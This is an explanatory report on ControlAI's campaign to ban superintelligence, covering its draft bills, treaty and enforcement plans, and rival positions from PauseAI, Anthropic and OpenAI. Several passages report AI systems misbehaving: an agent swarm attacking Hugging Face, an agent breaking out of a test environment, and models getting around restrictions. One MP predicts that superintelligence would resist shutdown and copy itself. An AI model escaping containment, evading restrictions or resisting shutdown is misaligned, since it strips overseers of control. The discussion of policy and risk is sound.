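# ControlAI's plan to ban superintelligence: its argument, its rivals and its results

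## What ControlAI is and how its aim changed from 2023 to 2025

ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Andrea Miotti founded it in London in October 2023 and is its chief executive. Its staff meet legislators, tell them that superintelligence could kill everyone, and ask them to take a public position on it. In its first nine months, ControlAI campaigned on three issues, one of which, deepfakes, has little to do with human extinction. It settled on a single subject only at the end of 2024.

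Definitions of superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) vary slightly. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes "systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined", while *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from outside ControlAI, defines it as AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Extinction risk is the risk that AI causes the death of all humans, as distinct from risks such as job loss or AI-assisted fraud.

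The link between superintelligence and extinction is the problem of alignment, which is how to build AI systems that want what people want. Connor Leahy (2024) wrote in *Conjecture* that nobody has solved it. Leahy distinguished it from the easier problem of control, which is how to build systems that do what they are told and nothing more. If developers solve neither problem, a system more capable than humanity may pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and people may be unable to stop it.

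ControlAI's theory of change, its account of how its activities should lead to its goal, works backwards from an international ban. A ban needs a coalition of powerful countries. Governments will join one, and accept the downsides, only if the officials who negotiate on security feel pressure from many directions at once. That pressure depends on legislators, journalists and voters knowing about the risk, and most of them have never heard anyone explain it. ControlAI therefore starts by explaining the risk. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, a 2026 funding plan by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, calls basic awareness "the primary bottleneck".

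ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025, according to Miotti and colleagues. It works in the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Germany. Andrea Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) lists one staff member each in Canada and Germany. According to ControlAI's *About Us*, it is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK, a common form for non-profits without shareholders, and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a type of non-profit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register lists gifts as its main source of funds.

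ControlAI also has close ties to Conjecture, a London AI company. Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour started Conjecture in March 2022, according to the company's *Our Story*. Leahy now directs ControlAI's work in the US, and Alfour co-wrote the 2026 funding plan. ControlAI lobbies for a ban on the most advanced AI, but its proposals would still allow the kind of product Conjecture was developing in 2024, a "bounded" system meant to carry out simple steps reliably and go no further.

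### Three campaigns, October 2023 to June 2024

ControlAI's first target was the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park at the start of November 2023. The leading AI companies were then promoting Responsible Scaling Policies, voluntary documents in which a developer states what safeguards it will add as its models reach given levels of dangerous ability, while it continues to build more capable ones. ControlAI wanted the summit not to endorse these policies. Its *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* objected that they let companies increase the power of their models "without limits or guardrails", even though the same companies admitted to a 10–25% chance that AGI would wipe out humanity. The summit's communiqué did not endorse the policies. ControlAI lists this as an achievement, along with the prime minister's refusal to use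 the term when asked. But a summit communiqué has many authors and ControlAI was only a few weeks old, so how much it contributed to the outcome is unknown.

The idea of a ban was already present in 2023, but ControlAI had not yet decided to campaign only for a ban on superintelligence. That October, shortly before the summit, it commissioned a YouGov poll of the British public. *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a newsletter from another campaign group, reported that 60% of respondents supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans. A press headline of 24 October, which ControlAI kept in its list of coverage, paired that finding with support for a ban on deepfakes.

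The second campaign ran through November and December 2023 and concerned the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. As negotiators were finishing the text, a proposal emerged to exempt foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other companies build their products. ControlAI opposed this, and its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* gives two reasons. An exemption would have left the most powerful AI unregulated. It would also have made small businesses and start-ups legally liable for harms that began in somebody else's model. A legislator could accept the second reason without holding any view about extinction. The exemption failed, and ControlAI claims credit, although many other groups were lobbying on the same clause.

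ControlAI then campaigned against deepfakes, meaning AI-generated voices, images or videos of real people, made without their consent, that a reasonable person would take for real. This campaign lasted the longest, from December 2023 to June 2024. ControlAI asked for a ban across the whole supply chain, so that the law would reach the makers of the technology as well as the people who misuse it. Its public material was about sexual abuse, fraud and harassment. It warned that one photo or ten seconds of someone's voice is enough to make a deepfake, and that AI can strip out any watermark meant to identify one. By the end of the campaign, according to ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 British legislators had endorsed the policy, and ControlAI had draft bills ready for the UK and the US. It had also joined a coalition "chiefly outside the AI risk sphere". Future of Life Institute's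 *Protecting Against Deepfakes* names some of the members, including the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

ControlAI later stopped working on deepfakes but has kept using the same method. It writes a draft law, takes it to legislators of every party and publishes the names of those who agree.

The deepfakes campaign also left ControlAI open to a charge of bad faith. If the founders' real worry was extinction, a campaign about faked pornography could look like an indirect way of winning power over AI companies. A commenter on the forum LessWrong accused ControlAI's leaders of "strategic conflation" of existential risk. Miotti rejected this with a dated list of public statements. Leahy addressed the House of Lords on extinction risk in September 2023 and argued the subject at the Cambridge Union that October, and Miotti wrote about it in *TIME* the same year. The list shows that the leaders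 never hid their view, though it has no entries between October 2023 and October 2024, roughly the period of the EU and deepfakes campaigns. Miotti offered only a handful of examples, so the gap proves little, but it is consistent with an organisation that was open about extinction while spending most of a year asking legislators for something else. Miotti and colleagues call the deepfakes campaign "a sincere effort" and say they still want legislation on deepfakes.

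### "A Narrow Path" and the Direct Institutional Plan

The change of direction became visible in October 2024 with two long documents. *The Compendium*, which Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two colleagues wrote, argues that the race to AGI endangers the human species. The other, *A Narrow Path*, takes the danger as given and asks what response would actually remove it for at least 20 years. The answer comes in three phases:

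- **Phase 0, Safety.** Countries immediately set up new institutions and pass laws that stop anyone from developing AI that humans cannot control. If they do this well, nobody builds superintelligence for the next 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those measures from collapsing under rivalry between states, or because a government or private group breaks ranks.
- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** With time in hand, researchers develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and learn to engineer AI that is safe by design. The aim is "transformative AI under human control".

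The 2024 plan would forbid superintelligence for two decades and use that time to learn how to build transformative AI safely. Miotti has since been less definite about what would follow a ban. In a forum reply written after the funding plan, Miotti called it unclear whether that work would ever include developing superintelligence safely, and said only that an enforced ban has to come first.

ControlAI took some months to change how it presented itself to the public. When Miotti discussed the new plan on a podcast, the group's website still said it wanted to control deepfakes, scaling and foundation models, according to the description of *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti*. In November 2024, staff began systematically briefing British legislators, and Miotti and colleagues date the exclusive focus on extinction risk to the end of that year. Staff ended each briefing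 by asking the legislator to publicly support a short campaign statement. The statement cites the warnings of extinction, praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls on the government to deliver the binding regulation it had promised, but does not call for a ban.

Within three months, more than 20 parliamentarians had signed, over a third of those briefed, and ControlAI took this pilot as proof that the approach worked. In March 2025 it launched the Direct Institutional Plan. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from legislators and civil servants to journalists, and persuade each of them to take a stance on those policies. ControlAI says any citizen or organisation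 can carry out the plan without asking permission. Countries would act at home first, and a treaty would follow once enough of them had done so.

ControlAI's aim was still settling in March 2025. On 14 March it answered a White House call for advice and described the danger as AGI, which it thought might be two to four years away. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) recommends a strong federal regulator with a licensing system, in which superintelligence is one of four prohibited capabilities. A year later the ban had become ControlAI's whole purpose. An older version of its About page gives its task as reducing "the risks to humanity from artificial intelligence". In the version that Longterm Wiki's *ControlAI About Page* copied in March 2026, the task is to prevent the extinction risk from superintelligence.

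### Why ControlAI dropped its other issues

Miotti and colleagues base their case for a single issue on the sacrifices a ban would require. Countries that adopt one will have to slow down general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages, and they may have to pay or pressure others into joining. At every stage, somebody will propose a half-measure that demands less. The three argue that people will resist these proposals only if they believe humanity will not survive unless countries prevent superintelligence. People who vaguely dislike AI do not believe this and will be content with a weak law that looks like action, so Miotti and colleagues consider such dislike "sometimes actively harmful" to their cause.

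Their cautionary example is the environmental movement. They say it took in anyone with warm feelings about the environment, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and ended up opposing nuclear energy and carbon capture, which would have helped against climate change. In their view, it got enormous attention but poor policies. Miotti also worries that if a coalition that includes people hostile to technology in general succeeded, it might go on to ban other things. ControlAI enforces its focus internally too. It counts a legislator's speech towards its targets only if the speech covers extinction or preventing superintelligence, and it counts time that staff spend promoting concerns such as job loss or autonomous weapons as failure.

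The comparison is weaker than ControlAI suggests. Cutting emissions means replacing most of the world's energy supply, and even a perfectly disciplined movement might have failed to do that. The nuclear power part of the example is stronger, because a movement did fight a technology that served one of its own goals.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that shares ControlAI's fear of superintelligence, takes the broader approach. *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an article about a closed meeting of left-wing and right-wing groups, gives the institute's list of large-scale risks: political chaos and a collapse in people's ability to know what is true, biological or cyber catastrophes, and loss of control over superhuman AI. The institute also launched the deepfakes coalition of February 2024, which ControlAI joined. The likely reasoning behind such alliances is that few voters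 put extinction first, but actors, parents and fraud victims already have a grievance against AI developers, and an alliance that includes them is harder to dismiss as a sect. A regulator set up to address those grievances, with powers to inspect and license, would also give a government much of what it needs to enforce a ban.

ControlAI agrees with the last point. Miotti and colleagues write that governments will ignore the demand if it comes from one small faction, so awareness has to spread throughout society. They want a wide range of people to unite behind a narrow subject, and think this is possible because almost nobody wants to die, whatever their politics. The disagreement is about whether a campaign focused on extinction can win wide support without help from other causes.

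ControlAI's own record gives no sign that talking about extinction drove British politicians away. The deepfakes campaign won the support of 64 legislators in about seven months, or nine a month. The extinction pilot won more than 20 in under three months, or at least seven a month. The comparison is only a rough one, because the deepfakes figure includes members of the Scottish Parliament and the two groups endorsed quite different texts. It also doesn't test the harder part of ControlAI's argument, that supporters won over on this one issue will hold out for a ban when someone offers them less.

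In 2026 ControlAI began asking legislators to introduce specific bills rather than only support regulation in general. It now invites British MPs to introduce a bill it wrote, and Miotti has announced the first American bill to ban superintelligence.

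## ControlAI's case for prohibition and what would be prohibited

ControlAI based the bill it wrote for British MPs on the argument that superintelligence could cause human extinction and that nobody knows how to control it. According to ControlAI, not building it is the only safeguard worried experts agree on, and companies and individual countries will not hold back on their own. The group concludes that a coalition of countries must forbid superintelligence and enforce the ban.

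### The argument for a ban

Miotti and colleagues base ControlAI's case on a "significant risk" that superintelligence would kill everyone, not on certainty. They report that most people find the danger intuitive once someone explains that developers are trying to build something very powerful that they do not understand and cannot predict. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, went further in PoliticsHome, writing that if developers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, nobody will control it, and it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. The case for a ban does not need this confident prediction about systems that do not exist yet, because a government that saw even a 10% chance of extinction would have reason enough to act.

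Miotti and colleagues argue that not building superintelligence is the only way of avoiding extinction that could win a real consensus among experts. In a footnote, they concede that some experts have "complicated ideas" about how to build it safely. But they say that none of those ideas has broad support, whereas most people in the field accept that superintelligence cannot kill anyone if nobody builds it.

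This agreement settles very little about whether to ban superintelligence. Nobody would die in plane crashes if nobody flew, but whether to ban flying depends on how often planes crash, what flying is worth and whether the ban would hold. Similarly, experts who agree that abstaining from superintelligence is safe can still disagree about how likely a disaster is, how much medical and economic progress a ban would prevent, and whether it would stop everyone or only the careful.

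Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary. But he opposes a permanent ban by one country, which he says would be "a guarantee of leaving the US behind" (*The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, 2026). He prefers letting developers build more capable general systems once they have shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they can control them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence is also conditional. It calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely, along with strong public support (quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

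ControlAI's point about consensus supports a conditional ban of this kind better than an unconditional one. If a mistake would be irreversible, it is reasonable to wait until most experts accept that a method is safe, but it does not follow that nobody should ever use it. In its 2024 plan, ControlAI had a period of 20 years in mind. Its draft bill, however, has no expiry date, and a developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed a safety code or meant to do good. Parliament could repeal the law, so the practical difference is that a developer with good enough evidence could go ahead under Marcus's rule but would first have to persuade Parliament under ControlAI's bill.

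ControlAI's case for a ban could still hold if every alternative is worse. Amadori, who co-wrote the funding plan, argues this in a personal essay, *The Three Filters*. The rival plans Amadori lists include technical safety research, racing so that a favoured company or country gets there first, and building a good superintelligence and letting it run the world. Amadori thinks almost all such plans fail. But a ban would also fail if countries would not join it or could not enforce it.

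A company or country is unlikely to stop alone because it would expect to end up at the mercy of one that continued. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, once AI has automated most of AI research, the best AI also produces the fastest improvements, so the leader keeps pulling ahead until it can overpower its rivals. Developers can also escape a national ban by moving abroad, so *Keep the Future Human* (2023) treats prohibited development as mostly an international matter.

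Game theory offers a possible reason for governments to sign a treaty despite the apparent benefits of racing to build superintelligence. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so agreements collapse. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that nobody race but will race if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium.

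A ban needs governments that believe the risk is substantial and that can check on each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that a government thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as world dominance would be good. If its rival holds back, racing is a bad bet once the chance of extinction passes one in eleven, or about 9%. If the rival is racing anyway, holding back gives up the chance of dominance and leaves much of the danger in place, so the government will probably race too. ControlAI uses its briefings to build belief in the risk, but a treaty would have to provide the checks.

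### What would be illegal

In the Direct Institutional Plan of March 2025, ControlAI proposed four measures that any country could adopt at once. They would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and prohibit dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, companies would have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities. They would also need a licence for advanced AI development.

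A ban on deliberate development would stop few developers by itself, since a company can describe a superintelligence project as work on a better research assistant. The precursor rules and licences cover such projects too. The requirement for proof before running a system is the hardest to meet, because evaluators learn what a system can do mostly by running it.

The British bill would turn this list into law. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it. Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026 without government support (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). ControlAI's draft text, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligent system by its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services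 or the police, and so seriously damage national security. The definition does not mention the system's own intelligence. The introduced bill uses the same wording, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes.

Nobody can safely test whether a system can defeat an army, so in practice the draft relies mainly on rules about precursors. These rules cover measurable resources, above all computing power, whose main suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much and for what. The draft also lists four skills: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. A system counts as having a skill if it can use it without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving these skills, for instance by filtering training data. The draft also bans automated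 AI research, which it defines as research where AI systems shape the aims or methods and no person approves them before each major stage.

Under the bill, anyone who works towards superintelligence, intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for life, and so could anyone who intentionally pursues automated AI research. A company could be liable for £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally order the model to be destroyed. The bill defines superintelligence narrowly, but it also treats deliberately making a system materially better at hacking as working towards superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence. A security firm that trains an AI to break into networks in order to protect them might therefore be committing the bill's most serious offence.

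The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (3 September 2026), gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. A new federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and advanced AI development would pause until the agency had its rules in place.

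The word "match" sets a low bar, because AI that only matches people across a broad range of tasks is closer to AGI than to superintelligence. When the sponsors unveiled the bill on 23 September, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported a stricter test: a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

The name has also become confusing. On 22 September Donald Trump told the United Nations that AI would be renamed "super intelligence", and a week later an executive order told federal agencies to use that term for all AI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the order does not change the legal definition, so it would not widen a bill that contains its own definition. But Americans who hear that a senator wants to ban superintelligence could now reasonably think the senator wants to ban AI.

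### Would the bills cover AI that already exists?

OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill's sponsors say that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. If an agent running on Astra fits both descriptions, the two bills would treat it very differently.

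| Test | Would the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| UK definition: power to defeat the army, government, intelligence services or police | Almost certainly not. It might "circumvent" a police force by hacking it, but it would also have to be capable of serious damage to national security. |
| UK precursor rules | Partly. Ordinary use stays legal. Training a successor in Britain to hack better, or letting the agent run AI research unsupervised, does not. |
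| US definition, "match or exceed" | Arguably yes, and a prosecutor could quote Brockman. |
| US definition, "exceeds" | Doubtful. It is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. |
| US definition, able to disempower humanity | Almost certainly not. |
| US precursor list | Yes, on the sponsors' own description. |

The last row is the basis of an objection Del Schlangen made in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026. The American bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows any of them. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Schlangen points out that the sponsors say models companies already run can do this and can hack, so by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw today's leading AI. He also objects that the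 bill punishes reckless violations as well as intentional ones, as ControlAI's draft also does.

Resistbot's September petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had already offered a partial reply, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. He argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. This is a fair answer to the complaint that superintelligence is hard to define. But Schlangen's complaint is that the precursor list is clear enough to apply and covers products already in use.

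Supporters would do better to accept the point. If AI that automates AI research is the last stage at which a government can intervene, the law has to cover it, even though companies have already reached that stage. Casar seems to be moving toward this position, and in November proposed a separate "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. But supporters who make this argument can no longer claim that the ban concerns only a hypothetical future machine.

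ControlAI could concede some points about the wording. Miotti and colleagues say that they wrote their drafts to give people something concrete to criticise and to prove that workable measures exist, and that the drafts are not meant as final law. The British draft is better evidence of workable measures than the American summary, because a company could work out from it most of what it had to stop doing.

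### Enforcement, and countries that refuse

ControlAI's draft bill would enforce the ban in Britain by letting inspectors enter business premises, operate a company's AI systems and test them without the company watching. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule. These powers wouldn't cover work done wholly outside the United Kingdom, so if the most capable systems come from elsewhere, the bill would do little by itself to reduce the risk of extinction. Its main use is diplomatic, because it would legally require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and to convene ministers from other countries twice a year. The resulting treaty should include ways to induce other states to join.

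ControlAI relies on others for the design of that treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for two decades. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Inspectors would check compliance, so members would not have to trust one another. MIRI's *Summary* adds sanctions and asset restrictions against states that keep building, and a procedure for leaving the agreement.

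MIRI's treaty would also go beyond superintelligence and halt all work that advances general AI, possibly for decades, because nobody knows at what point development becomes impossible to reverse. ControlAI's paper on enforcement cites the treaty's articles as an example of the checks ControlAI has in mind. A ban with those checks would leave specialised AI and existing products alone, but it would stop companies from making their general models more capable.

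The United States and China matter most, but ControlAI's method can work only in the United States. Miotti and colleagues want to focus on the G7 because it contains the most powerful countries that they are confident they can influence democratically, and China is not among them. They think the plan can succeed either if both powers conclude that joining serves their interests, or if the coalition is strong enough without China to deter it from building superintelligence.

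The ControlAI paper addresses a harder case in which neither superpower cooperates at first. It is a plan for middle powers, countries that cannot win a race to superintelligence or stop one alone. Without a coalition, such a country can at best ally with a superpower and hope that the winner respects its independence. The proposed agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population, a threshold the European Union and India together would roughly meet. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop buying AI services from them. If an outsider's research crossed agreed red lines, all members would respond together, moving from sanctions to embargoes and then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous AI research as an imminent armed attack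 and claim a right of self-defence.

The hope is that each superpower would see joining as a way to weaken the other, and that the last holdout would then give in. This could work only if the coalition formed early. The paper acknowledges that a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept total isolation for a chance at permanent dominance. The coalition would then have only military force left, and it is hard to believe that a group of middle powers would attack the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

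The coalition might also break up before it got that far, because the United States could threaten or reward members one at a time until some left. When a critic raised this, one of the paper's authors agreed that the first version had not dealt with it and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. The same author said that the real protection would be a deep conviction among members' leaders that superintelligence threatens their countries' existence. The plan for coercing countries that refuse therefore depends on leaders holding this conviction, as does the plan for persuading them.

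Even if both superpowers joined, inspectors would have to be able to find violations. Sanders told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on nuclear weapons despite their differences. Their inspectors could count missiles. Inspectors can count AI chips in a similar way because, as *Keep the Future Human* explains, the only known way to make powerful general AI is to use enormous amounts of computation. But if researchers found a way to train dangerous systems on a small number of ordinary chips, a violator could hide the work in an office building, and a register of large data centres would miss it.

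MIRI's own proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, acknowledges that some possible developments in AI "would preclude a robust monitoring and verification regime". The restrictions on research are supposed to stop anyone from making such discoveries, but a few people working on an idea are much harder to detect than a data centre. This is a good reason to start early, but also a reason to doubt that a ban could last for decades, because a single discovery that cut the need for chips could leave inspectors unable to detect violations by counting chips.

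## Where pause campaigners and AI companies disagree with it

PauseAI, a volunteer campaign group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty much like ControlAI's, with inspectors who track AI chips. But it would halt the training of all powerful general AI, not only work on superintelligence. Anthropic and OpenAI support neither proposal. Both companies argued in November 2026 for slower or limited progress, but they still plan to build more capable AI.

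### What PauseAI would stop

PauseAI has published several versions of its proposal. PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training anything more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. PauseAI (2025) replaced the name with three tests. The pause would cover any general AI system that meets one of them:

- more than a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model
- more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training
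- an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects

GPT-4 scored about 86% on that exam, and other leading models passed the mark in 2024. A company would therefore need permission even to train a new model weaker than the ones it already sells. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would stay legal.

Under PauseAI's proposal, an international agency would decide when training could resume. PauseAI compares the agency to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. It would approve large training runs one at a time, and only if the developer could guarantee safety, so the pause has no end date. If alignment turns out to be impossible, PauseAI says, nobody should ever train such systems. PauseAI (2026) would also let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman system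 already known to be safe, for instance because they objected to the values its developers had given it.

PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to start pausing at once, but it does not expect any of them to hold back for long while rivals continue. Its treaty would need both the United States and China, and no single country could veto it. It would also have to come faster than ordinary treaties, which take years. PauseAI cites polls in which 64–69% of Americans support a pause. It also invites readers to join the movement or act on their own. It probably relies on volunteers because the treaty needs governments everywhere, and a small paid staff could not campaign in every country.

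| | PauseAI | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Training of general AI above the limits | Work on superintelligence and its precursors, such as automated AI research |
| When it starts to bite | Immediately, for every leading developer | When a developer's work reaches a precursor |
| What ends it | The agency's approval of a particular training run | No built-in end; legislators would have to repeal the law |
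| Who is asked to act | Volunteers, and through them governments worldwide | Legislators first, mainly in the G7, with citizens and journalists adding pressure |

ControlAI draws only part of this contrast itself. In forum comments, Miotti distinguishes a campaign focused on superintelligence from "omnicause anti-technologism", without naming PauseAI. PauseAI's proposal includes measures that ControlAI would probably consider distractions. It would ban training AI on copyrighted material, partly to slow the growth of inequality, and make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their models. The other differences in the table come from comparing the two groups' documents. The last is mostly one of emphasis, since Miotti "completely" agrees that only a strong public movement driving government regulation can solve the problem.

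### Where a ban and a pause overlap

ControlAI's ban would also stop work already under way, because leading companies use AI to automate parts of their research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the treaty that ControlAI cites as a model for enforcement. That treaty comes even closer to a pause, because it would halt development only until development can proceed without the risks the paper describes.

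The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban but is structured as a pause, because the ban would end once scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. According to the Marketing AI Institute, he concluded that such a ban would need an officially approved place to build superintelligence, under governments that already control armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

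Ball's objection also applies to PauseAI, because the agency it proposes would need a guarantee of safety before the system existed. That condition could be met if scientists accepted indirect evidence, such as a well-tested theory that had correctly predicted how weaker systems behave. But they would have to decide how much evidence is enough, and a mistake could be fatal.

ControlAI avoids the problem by not promising that development will resume. Miotti leaves open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence and insists only that an enforced ban comes first. Miotti expects powerful AI to keep disrupting society under the ban, so the next task would be to build institutions that can cope with it and keep enforcing the ban. ControlAI itself might close down. Both ControlAI and PauseAI would forbid superintelligence now without ruling it out forever, so they differ less than the words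 "ban" and "pause" suggest. Unlike ControlAI, PauseAI has described a procedure for permitting it.

The Sanders-Casar bill combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause, but the pause is much weaker than PauseAI's. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the pause would end once the new federal agency had set safety rules and a model review process, even if no one had solved alignment. Companies could then make their models more capable, short of the banned level.

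Others want to slow the development of superintelligence without stopping it. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed spreading it over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, said the delay would give society more time to prepare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, began to ask for something similar two months later.

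### The companies' case for continuing

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster depends on how developers train their models, how well they can see what is happening inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Amodei concludes that good choices can make the risks "very small". Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and safe AI is possible, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

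This plan works well only if a careful company is near the front. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Anthropic adopts a safety practice, and some candidates choose to work there because of it. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can exert similar pressure. Amodei admits that although Anthropic has more influence when it leads, its leading also speeds up the whole field.

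*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) makes the case for using frontier models in safety research. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. The essay compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

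Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. If the forecast is even roughly right, many people whom AI could have saved would die during a long ban on general AI. A ban on superintelligence alone would lead to fewer of these deaths, but nobody knows how many of the cures need systems more capable than it would allow.

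Two developments persuaded Amodei to ask for a slower pace. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet. The September plan has three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, limits on the rate of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei called for American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

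Anthropic also decided on its own to postpone its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on advancing its models to safety projects. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on LessWrong suspected that Anthropic might have had other work for its computers in those weeks anyway, though the staff transfer is harder to explain that way.

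OpenAI published its proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The proposal says that continuing to build smarter AI is imperative, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each threshold. OpenAI argues that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors in September, when it stopped work on its strongest models because an agent had broken out of a closed test environment.

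According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal names no first limit, no body to check compliance and no penalty. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. This measure is convenient, but developers can train a model to hack or to pursue long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a dangerous model could stay under the limit.

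OpenAI's leaders now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. ControlAI shares that preference, but the two disagree about who should hold developers to it and how soon.

### How ControlAI and other critics answer

ControlAI rejects the idea that a careful country or company must build superintelligence first. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, similarly argues that a technology nobody can control would strip every state of its sovereignty, including the state that built it. This is a good answer if the winner of the race could not control the superintelligence it built. Amodei thinks a careful winner could, so the disagreement about racing depends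 on the disagreement about alignment.

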